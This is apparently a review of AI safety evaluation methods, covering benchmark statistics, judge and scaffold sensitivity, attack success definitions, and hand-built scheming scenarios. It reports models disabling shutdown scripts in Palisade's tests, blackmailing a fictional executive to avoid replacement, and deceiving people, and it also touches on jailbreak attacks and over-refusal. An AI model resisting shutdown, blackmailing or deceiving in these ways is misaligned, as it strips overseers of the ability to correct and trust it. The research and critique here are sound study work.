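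OpenAI reported that its o1 model answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. From a published chart, Beyer and colleagues estimated that o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 247 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 232 of 250 harmless requests, compared with 222 for Claude. The first difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.004) but the second is not (p ≈ 0.12), so the public datasets alone could not establish both improvements. OpenAI's larger internal datasets did support the claim.

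These calculations assume that each request adds independent information. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked this assumption for AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 requests, and found that more than 45% were nearly identical to another request on the list. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, a 2024 list, was less repetitive. By the looser standard, 16% of its requests were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

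Duplicate requests make an attack success rate look more precise than it is. If 520 requests came in 130 groups of four, and the requests in each group always succeeded or failed together, the true standard error would be twice the reported one. In practice the difference is probably smaller, since a slight rewording can change a model's answer. Duplicates also give repeated goals more weight in the overall rate, so a goal that appears four times counts four times.

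Reusing datasets spreads these flaws. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts*. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 the year before. If two benchmarks share requests, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it appears.

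Developers used few of the available datasets. Röttger and colleagues examined the documents for 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024. Only 16 reported any safety results, and these used 14 open datasets in total, six of them only once. The two most common, TruthfulQA (eight uses) and the social bias test BBQ (six uses), are not lists of harmful requests. A red-teaming dataset from Anthropic was used three times. Eleven of the 16 releases used undisclosed datasets, so outsiders could not check whether the requests were comparable.

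### Fixed sets, open-ended search and ordinary conversations

A fixed set is still the best way to find out which of two systems does better on particular requests, or whether a new version has improved. Both systems are tested on the same mix of requests, so the mix cannot explain a difference in their attack success rates. Small sets also save money. Beyer and colleagues note that some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, and that 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. The savings disappear if every study picks its own subset, because later researchers have to rerun the older methods on the subset they chose.

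Fixed prompt sets become less useful as models improve. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI said that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, which "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. It replaced the set with harder conversations based on real use. OpenAI built these around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

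Selecting requests that a model has failed on can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, independently of each other. On a set of the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time, although they are equally safe. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. How well this result reflects a general difference in safety depends partly on which models' failures supplied the requests.

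Open-ended search can find failures that no list contains. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. Search is a good way to find out whether a system can produce a certain kind of harm at all, because one confirmed example is enough to show that it can. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the attacker's instructions may have directed the search elsewhere. Success rates from searches on two systems are also hard to compare, because an attacker who adapts to each system tests them on different requests.

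How often ordinary users receive harmful answers is a separate question that requires a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and used these replies to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Error rates on OpenAI's set of difficult conversations are much less useful for this purpose because, as OpenAI warns, they do not represent average use. The forecast's sample excludes users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data, as well as conversations that include images or audio. The forecast is also unreliable for determined attackers, who may account for very few of the past conversations and can change their requests once they have access to the new model.

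## Answer formats and judge prompts in safety benchmarks

Even with a fixed set of questions, researchers have to decide how to present each one to the model, what form the answer should take and how to score it. Several 2026 studies changed these choices while keeping the questions the same, and some model rankings reversed.

### A safety loss under one scaffold

Most safety scores come from sending a model one question at a time. In commercial products, the model often runs inside a scaffold, a program that splits a task into steps, calls the model several times and combines the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores still hold in this setting, using six leading models of early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

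The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias using passages that sometimes don't contain the answer, in which case the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a third set tests for sycophancy by having a user state their views before asking for the model's opinion. These three are multiple-choice. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful.

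Each model answered in four setups. In the first, it answered the question directly. In the second, ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, another copy of the model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (the workers) answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

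Gringras preregistered the hypotheses, the scoring and a margin of two percentage points for treating setups as equivalent. Gringras deviated from this plan in some ways, such as adding Mistral and replacing the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test facts about AI. Gringras also excluded 2,696 faulty records, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from the wrong Gemini model.

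Among the remaining 60,112 answers, the share scored as safe was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The first three were equivalent within the preregistered margin. Map-reduce caused about one extra failure for every 14 questions compared with direct questions.

Safety dropped only with map-reduce, although Gringras had expected it to decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex. Gringras therefore recorded the prompts inside 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. Most workers thus answered without seeing the options, and the final call had to pick one using their answers.

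Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When five models reasoned at length and could see the answer options, their scores on 200 questions changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points. Gringras then gave the answer options back to the map-reduce workers and tested this on 100 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
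|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers (60%). The new worker prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version of the study, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The revised paper's conclusion is more cautious, which the results for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 justify.

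A scaffold's instructions can also change scores even when no answer options are missing. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to review its answer. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points. Much of the loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, where the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models.

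### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested answer format directly. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions included some from the general knowledge benchmark MMLU and the AI facts that had been mislabelled as sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
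| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The post had reported 83.0% for multiple-choice BBQ, which made the difference 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The open-ended figure has not changed.

The two columns differ in scoring method as well as format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by matching letters, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark would also have raised the last two rows, but they did not rise. However, the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy alone. The AI facts are a weak control because, with ten questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

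On sycophancy, the format also changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended ones. Each 15-point lead is based on 70 questions and has a standard error of up to about 8 points. In the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5%, so GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to the smaller sample. The evidence that Opus benefits more than GPT-5.2 from the open-ended format is stronger than the evidence that the ranking reverses.

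Leaderboards often use a single answer format. For example, Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page describes responses from the HELM Safety leaderboard, which presents BBQ as forced multiple choice. In Gringras's comparison, the five models' BBQ scores spanned 6.7 points in the multiple-choice format and 2.5 points in the open-ended format, so some of the differences between models on a multiple-choice leaderboard may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

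### Variance shares and a combined score

Gringras also divided the variance in the results among its sources, counting each answer as 1 if safe and 0 if not. The benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Before the exclusions, the benchmark's share was 19.3% and the scaffold's 0.4%.

A share of 0.5% sounds negligible, but a seven-point loss in one of four setups produces a share of about that size. The four safety rates average 0.7365, so the variance between setups divided by the total variance is roughly

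$$\frac{\tfrac14\left(0.0225^2+0.0145^2+0.0135^2+0.0505^2\right)}{0.7365\times 0.2635}=\frac{0.00086}{0.194}\approx 0.4\%.$$

The denominator is large because single answers vary between 0 and 1, far more than averages do. The scaffold's share also leaves out effects that differ between models. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart. The benchmark's share is large mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others, which does not show which model is safer.

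Gringras used generalizability theory, as Noël did for evaluation awareness, to test whether one combined score could rank the models. The estimated reliability was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879), up from 0.000 (0 to 0.752) before the exclusions. The revised interval includes both zero, which would mean the combined score carries no information about which model is safer, and values above 0.80, the usual minimum for reliability. The interval is wide partly because it comes from resampling only five models, and a random resample of five usually contains only three or four different ones.

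The post treated the estimate of zero as proof that researchers must report benchmarks separately. The interval around that estimate reached 0.752, so it could not support this conclusion, and the revised paper says the data cannot settle the question. Leaving out sycophancy raises the estimate to 0.58, so the estimate also depends on which benchmarks go into the score.

Individual results are better evidence for separate reporting. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, while the average over five models barely changed. Gemini's combined score of 89.6% for direct questions looks like the best of the six, but it excludes sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores.

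### Twelve prompts for one judge

Scoring can change a result even when the answers stay the same. In a side test, Gringras's program for extracting answer letters mistook the pronoun "I" for an option, which inflated the gap between two commercial scaffolds from 15 points to 48. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of with a judge model, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

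In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of a judge model's prompt affects its judgments. Six models responded once to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response with 12 prompts, all based on the same definition of harm. The prompts told it to assess either each claim separately or the response as a whole, with or without the role of an expert. Each of these four combinations had three wordings.

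The share of DeepSeek V3 responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or role changed the share by up to 20.1 points. The factors Zhang set out to test had much smaller effects. Averaged over the six models, judging the whole response instead of each claim raised the harmful rate by 2.9 points, and leaving out the expert role raised it by 1.5 points.

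The 20.1 figure is the largest swing for any model, so comparing it with these averages exaggerates the contrast. Averaging Zhang's results the same way gives harmful rates of 11.0%, 8.4% and 17.0% for the three wordings. The spread of 8.6 points is still about three times the larger design effect.

Zhang suggests that small differences in how the prompts describe the judge, such as calling it a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the third wording also gave the highest rates when the prompt assigned the judge no role.

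Most of the sensitivity to the judge's prompt comes from copyright requests. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests are a quarter of HarmBench, so they can account for about 10 points of the variation in the overall rate, which averaged about 12 points over the six models. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. For chemical and biological requests, the range was only 4.3 points, so a benchmark without copyright requests would probably have been much less sensitive to the prompt.

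### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Different evaluators often use different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or on the evaluator's definition.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same responses. One searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers and four were prompts for GPT-4o. The responses came from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B under two attacks, using the requests in AdvBench. One attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and the other removes the refusal direction from the model's activations.

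One author labelled the GCG responses by hand and found that the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. Six of the evaluators also gave the two models success rates within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier gave a higher rate for Llama 2 (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave a higher rate for Llama 3 (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). Only the difference found with the moderation tool remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

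Judged by the human labels, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. Some of these misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, since one person made all the labels. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, so the reversal depends partly on the tool's clear mistakes.

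The comparison between the attacks was much more stable. Under all eight evaluators, removing the refusal direction succeeded more often than GCG, by 58 to 91 points.

### Judges, rules and reruns compared

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) compared several of these choices within one system for auditing models. The system records every measurement choice in a written specification, so researchers can change one and keep the rest. In the main example, Grok 4.3 played a user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also judged whether its own replies were deceptive, and it scored 82% of the conversations as free of violations.

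Generating the conversations again from the same scenarios gave rates between 82% and 87%. Other choices mattered more:

| Change to the deception audit | Share of conversations without violations |
|---|---|
| New judgements of the same conversations | 81% to 83% |
| New conversations from the same scenarios | 82% to 87% |
| Type of pressure from the user | 77% to 87% |
| Looser or stricter standard of evidence | about 80% to over 90% |
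| GPT-5.5 as the simulated user | over 90% |
| Different judge | 80% to 95% |

Two judges can produce similar overall rates and still disagree about individual conversations. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges' rates were only two points apart, but the judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations.

The level also depends on the rule for combining the judge's verdicts. A conversation fails if it violates any of up to ten criteria, so each extra criterion, like each extra attack attempt, gives the judge another chance to make a mistake and can lower the score even if the system's behaviour stays the same. If the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation on each criterion, independently of the others, a perfectly honest system would score 82% with ten criteria. The judge's actual error rate is unknown.

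Fogliato and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other safety concepts. Rerunning the audit changed the rates by only a few points, and which choice had the largest effect depended on the concept. For responses to a person in crisis, the rate under the worst elicitation method differed from the rate under a natural mixture by more than 30 points. Failing a conversation only if it violated most of the applicable criteria changed the rate by 8 points. Elicitation also had the largest effect for the representation of disabled people, though the effect was smaller than for crisis responses. For guessing users' sensitive attributes, no change of judge, scoring rule or elicitation method changed the rate by more than about 6 points.

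The 30-point effect is not necessarily an error. The worst case and the natural mixture answer different questions, and a developer might want to know both. For deception, where the judge had the largest effect, the judges were scoring the same conversations and still disagreed about which system did better:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.5 | Score for Opus 4.7 | Score for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
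| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges each ranked their own model first. Favouritism is one possible cause, but the Grok judge did not rank Grok first, and the judges also had very different standards. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus. With 120 conversations per system, the standard error of the difference is about 4 to 6 points, and the gap was 18 points in one direction and 17 in the other.

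### Which gaps between models survive

Fogliato and colleagues suggest not basing decisions on a gap between two systems if switching to another reasonable measurement shifts results by more than that gap. This rule is cautious, but it can reject stable results. Changing the judge's prompt moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 24.2 points, far more than its gap to the next-worst model, yet DeepSeek ranked last under all 12 prompts. A stricter prompt raised most models' rates together, which left the order at the bottom unchanged.

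It is more informative to calculate the gap separately under each alternative. A positive number below means that the first model looks safer.

| Comparison | What changed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Next-worst model over DeepSeek V3, harmful requests | 12 judge prompts | 5.0 to 15.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 over GLM-5, harmful requests | 12 judge prompts | −1.8 to 7.2 |
| Opus 4.6 over Llama 4, four benchmarks | 4 setups | 1.8 to 18.2 |
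| Opus 4.7 over Grok 4.3, deception | 3 judges | 2 to 30 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7, deception | 3 judges | −17 to 18 |

Only DeepSeek's position is clearly robust here, and only to changes in one judge's prompt. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 stay ahead of Llama 4 and Grok 4.3, but in each case one measurement reduces the gap to about 2 points, which for deception is less than the variation between reruns. No gap size guarantees that a ranking will hold, since a 5-point gap held across 12 prompts while an 18-point gap reversed with a new judge. For deception in particular, a claim that one leading model is safer than another needs support from several judges, preferably including one whose developer has no model in the comparison.

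## Hand-built scenarios for scheming, blackmail and shutdown resistance

Some of the best-known findings about AI misbehaviour each come from a single elaborate scenario, rather than from a safety benchmark with hundreds of questions. The researcher gives the model a role, a goal, a set of emails or files and an opportunity to misbehave, then runs the same text many times. Many of these scenarios test for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the model's developers or users did not intend.

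If a model blackmails somebody in one run, it is capable of blackmail in at least that setting. Repeating the same prompt measures the rate for that prompt more precisely, but doesn't show how often the model would blackmail people in other settings or why it blackmailed somebody in this one. The model might be protecting itself, following an instruction to pursue its goal, or continuing the story as such stories usually go.

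### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research had models solve simple maths problems inside a computer environment. Partway through, a notice warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for its next problem. The model could accept this and leave the problems unfinished, or disable the shutdown script. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". The middle rows below show the first results with that instruction, as reported in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*.

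| Instruction about shutdown | Model | Runs with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | o3 | 79 of 100 |
| Allow it | codex-mini | 12 of 100 |
| Allow it | o3 | 7 of 100 |
| Allow it | o4-mini | 1 of 100 |
| Allow it | Claude, Gemini and Grok models | 0 |
| Allow it, even with the task unfinished | codex-mini | 47% |

Critics objected that the prompt also told the models to finish the problems, which they couldn't do after a shutdown. Palisade responded with four clearer versions, the strongest of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". These reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script.

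Codex-mini's sabotage rate rose from 12% to 47% even though the later instruction was clearer. Palisade had also made small changes to the setup, and moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt, so this change should have reduced sabotage. Palisade does not know why it increased sabotage instead.

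### Making shutdown the priority

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilds the environment and examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to find out why it resisted. The paper counts a run as compliant only if the model immediately asks for the next task, which triggers the shutdown. A model that looked through the files first would fail this test, although Palisade would not have counted that as sabotage. The table shows the share of compliant runs, out of 1,000 per condition for Gemini and 500 for each OpenAI model.

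| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | Not reported |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply with the instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

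The rise from 84% to 100% comes partly from stating the priority and partly from telling the model to keep requesting tasks. The second instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently interpreting this as the way to accept a shutdown. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than their own. The two groups disagreed about whether clear instructions stop the resistance partly because they had written different clear instructions. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, compared the two groups' prompts on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and its looser definition of sabotage. BlueDot's *shutdown resistance revisited* reports sabotage in 15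 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's. Palisade's own rate with its prompt was 23.4% over 1,000 runs. The gap between 15% and 23.4% is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the BlueDot and Palisade setups may still have differed.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

Palisade's researchers agree that the models mostly resist shutdown in order to finish the task, and say they never claimed the models have a general survival drive. They add that some of the models they tested still resisted when told that shutdown takes precedence.

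Palisade also looked for a survival motive. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Warning that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", raised resistance in every model tested, but in Google DeepMind's experiment the threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect. Both results make sense if a threat matters only when it is unclear which instruction takes priority, because Google DeepMind added its threat to a prompt that had already made this clear. A commenter on Palisade's post found something similar. When the prompt described the test as a game in which a shutdown notice changes what earns points, adding the "never run again" warning did not noticeably increase resistance.

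What such behaviour predicts is still disputed. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that a model that disables a script to finish its maths is already treating survival as a means to its goal. An explicit instruction can block that one act, but nobody can list every harmful act that the same reasoning might lead to. One of the post's authors replied that the source of the goal matters, because the prompt can limit a goal that it supplies, whereas a goal of the model's own would carry over from one conversation to the next. Both positions are compatible with all the rates above, so more runs of the maths test would not settle the argument. Another commenter suggested a better test, which would train a goal into the model and then put shutdown in conflict with it.

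*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will, and that some will do so when resisting would cause an existential catastrophe. It accepts that Palisade's later paper supports the first claim, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models are evidence against widespread resistance. The third claim needs evidence from situations very different from a maths quiz.

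### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", by Lynch and colleagues, used a longer story. The model is an assistant with access to a company's email, where it learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down later that day. The researchers then check whether it threatens to reveal the affair. They tested 16 models, and their main finding was that models from every developer did harmful things in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

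Lynch and colleagues varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. According to Hryszko's summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026), some models used blackmail even when the replacement would have shared their goals. Giving models instructions, such as not to jeopardise human safety, made blackmail less common but did not end it.

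Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers could not control what the model believed. Claude might have been more likely to remark that the scenario looked like a test in runs where it was already leaning towards refusal. The comparison is still a reason for caution about low rates from models that recognise tests. Researchers also try to measure this recognition from activations.

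Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had contrived the story. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), they conceded in the supplementary materials that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The resulting rates therefore describe a situation in which blackmail was close to the only option. In an altered version by Gomez, which Hryszko also describes, giving the models an independently run channel for raising concerns cut the average blackmail rate across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

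### A few sentences about trust

Hryszko kept the affair, the planned replacement and the model's goal, and added one of three short paragraphs to the system prompt. The neutral version gave facts about the company, the trusting version told the model that its colleagues valued its judgement, and the distrustful version mentioned doubts about AI and an upcoming performance review. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in blackmail or other coercion, such as sabotage.

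| Model | Neutral | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trusting paragraph cut Gemini's rate by more than half. The neutral paragraph was equally long, so length cannot explain the drop. But the trusting version also told the model that nobody was testing it, so the effect may not come from trust alone. The other three models misbehaved too rarely for the experiment to detect such an effect.

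These rates are much lower than those in the original study. Hryszko suggests that developers may have since trained their models against the scenario, or that a single reply puts less pressure on a model than a longer interaction. The second explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 blackmails the executive in about 70% of runs in another implementation that also asks for only one reply. Whatever the cause, Claude Opus 4 rarely resorts to blackmail in Hryszko's version of the story but often does in Anthropic's, so a researcher who ran only one version would reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

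### Whether self-preservation causes the blackmail

Models often write about their own survival before they send a blackmail threat. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether those sentences affect the decision. From each of four open-weight models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Because a model can restate a deleted idea later, they repeated the removal until the idea stayed out of the reasoning.

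Sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and losing them barely changed what the model did. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly a rationalisation. The threat in the emails could still influence the model even if it never wrote about self-preservation, and testing that requires changing the emails.

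*Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends careful changes to the prompt as the most effective way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour, but warns that researchers may not know how the model interprets a given change. In one of its cases, DeepSeek R1 deceived a user to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. *Model Incrimination* likewise treats misbehaviour as the start of an investigation, because confusion can produce the same act as bad intent.

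### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. Later, Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

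They first complain that striking anecdotes spread more widely than the details of how researchers obtained them. In a well-known example, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. Reports of this seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

They also argue that many studies lack a suitable control condition or null hypothesis (an account of what the results would look like if nothing interesting were happening). Perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, because any model will sometimes depart from it through chance or confusion. As a control for the shutdown tests, they propose telling a model to recommend one dessert, letting it learn that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers. If it wavers as much as it does in the shutdown tests, those tests may only show how models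 handle conflicting instructions.

The complaint about controls applies more to Palisade's first results than to the blackmail study, which varied the threat and the goal conflict. Google DeepMind's version, in which the shutdown comes after the task, is close to what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. But researchers cannot tell from a control condition within one story whether the result would hold in another, and the control can mislead if they tuned the story first.

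Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time whether or not anybody threatens it. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each one 20 times. There is a 79% chance that, in at least one version, the model misbehaves in three or more of the 20 runs, a rate of at least 15%. The researcher keeps that version, runs it again without the threat as a control, and gets a rate of about 5%. The threat appears to have tripled the rate, even though it had no effect.

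### Eleven scenarios in place of one

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), also at the UK AI Security Institute, call this problem circular analysis in *Propensity Inference* and tried to limit it. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they too had to revise them until some appeared. But they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenario, instead of only on the version most likely to produce misbehaviour.

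The finished study had 11 environments, 23 models and over 600,000 runs. In each environment, the researchers independently varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own, such as a threat of replacement or human oversight. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, and incidental details such as the date. The statistical model adds up the effects on the log-odds of misbehaviour:

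$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of misbehaviour, $b$ is a baseline for each model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%, so the researchers can compare effects between models that misbehave often and models that rarely do.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the variation. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models choose these acts for their consequences, but the cues about whether the acts would achieve anything were subtler than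 the threats.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* presents these results as evidence that earlier examples partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more careful and does not call the behaviour it measures "misaligned". In one environment, the latest Claude models almost never misbehaved without a goal conflict, which looks like strategic behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often failed to send an urgent email because they were asking the user for clarification. A reasonable assistant might do the same when it notices a conflict.

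### Rare failures and existence proofs

Defenders of single scenarios reply that one threatening email is enough to refute the claim that a model's training prevents blackmail, without any estimate of how often the model sends them. Rare failures can also matter a great deal. A model that makes threats in one conversation out of 10,000 would do so 100 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time, so it makes sense to search for the conditions that bring the behaviour out.

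Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but argue that judging the risk requires knowing whether the behaviour recurs. In their analogy, a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once may have made a mistake, but a pattern of wrong calls suggests cheating. They also argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence, because lowering it invites groupthink and the field could lose its credibility.

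The defence works for claims about what a model did. It is weaker for claims about motive, because a threatening email does not prove that the model wanted to survive. How hard the researchers searched also matters, because a behaviour that turns up on the second attempt is probably more common than one that takes months of rewriting. Palisade's researchers accept this point and say they found shutdown resistance on roughly their second attempt, but readers can't tell that from the published rates.

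### Scenarios that enter the training data

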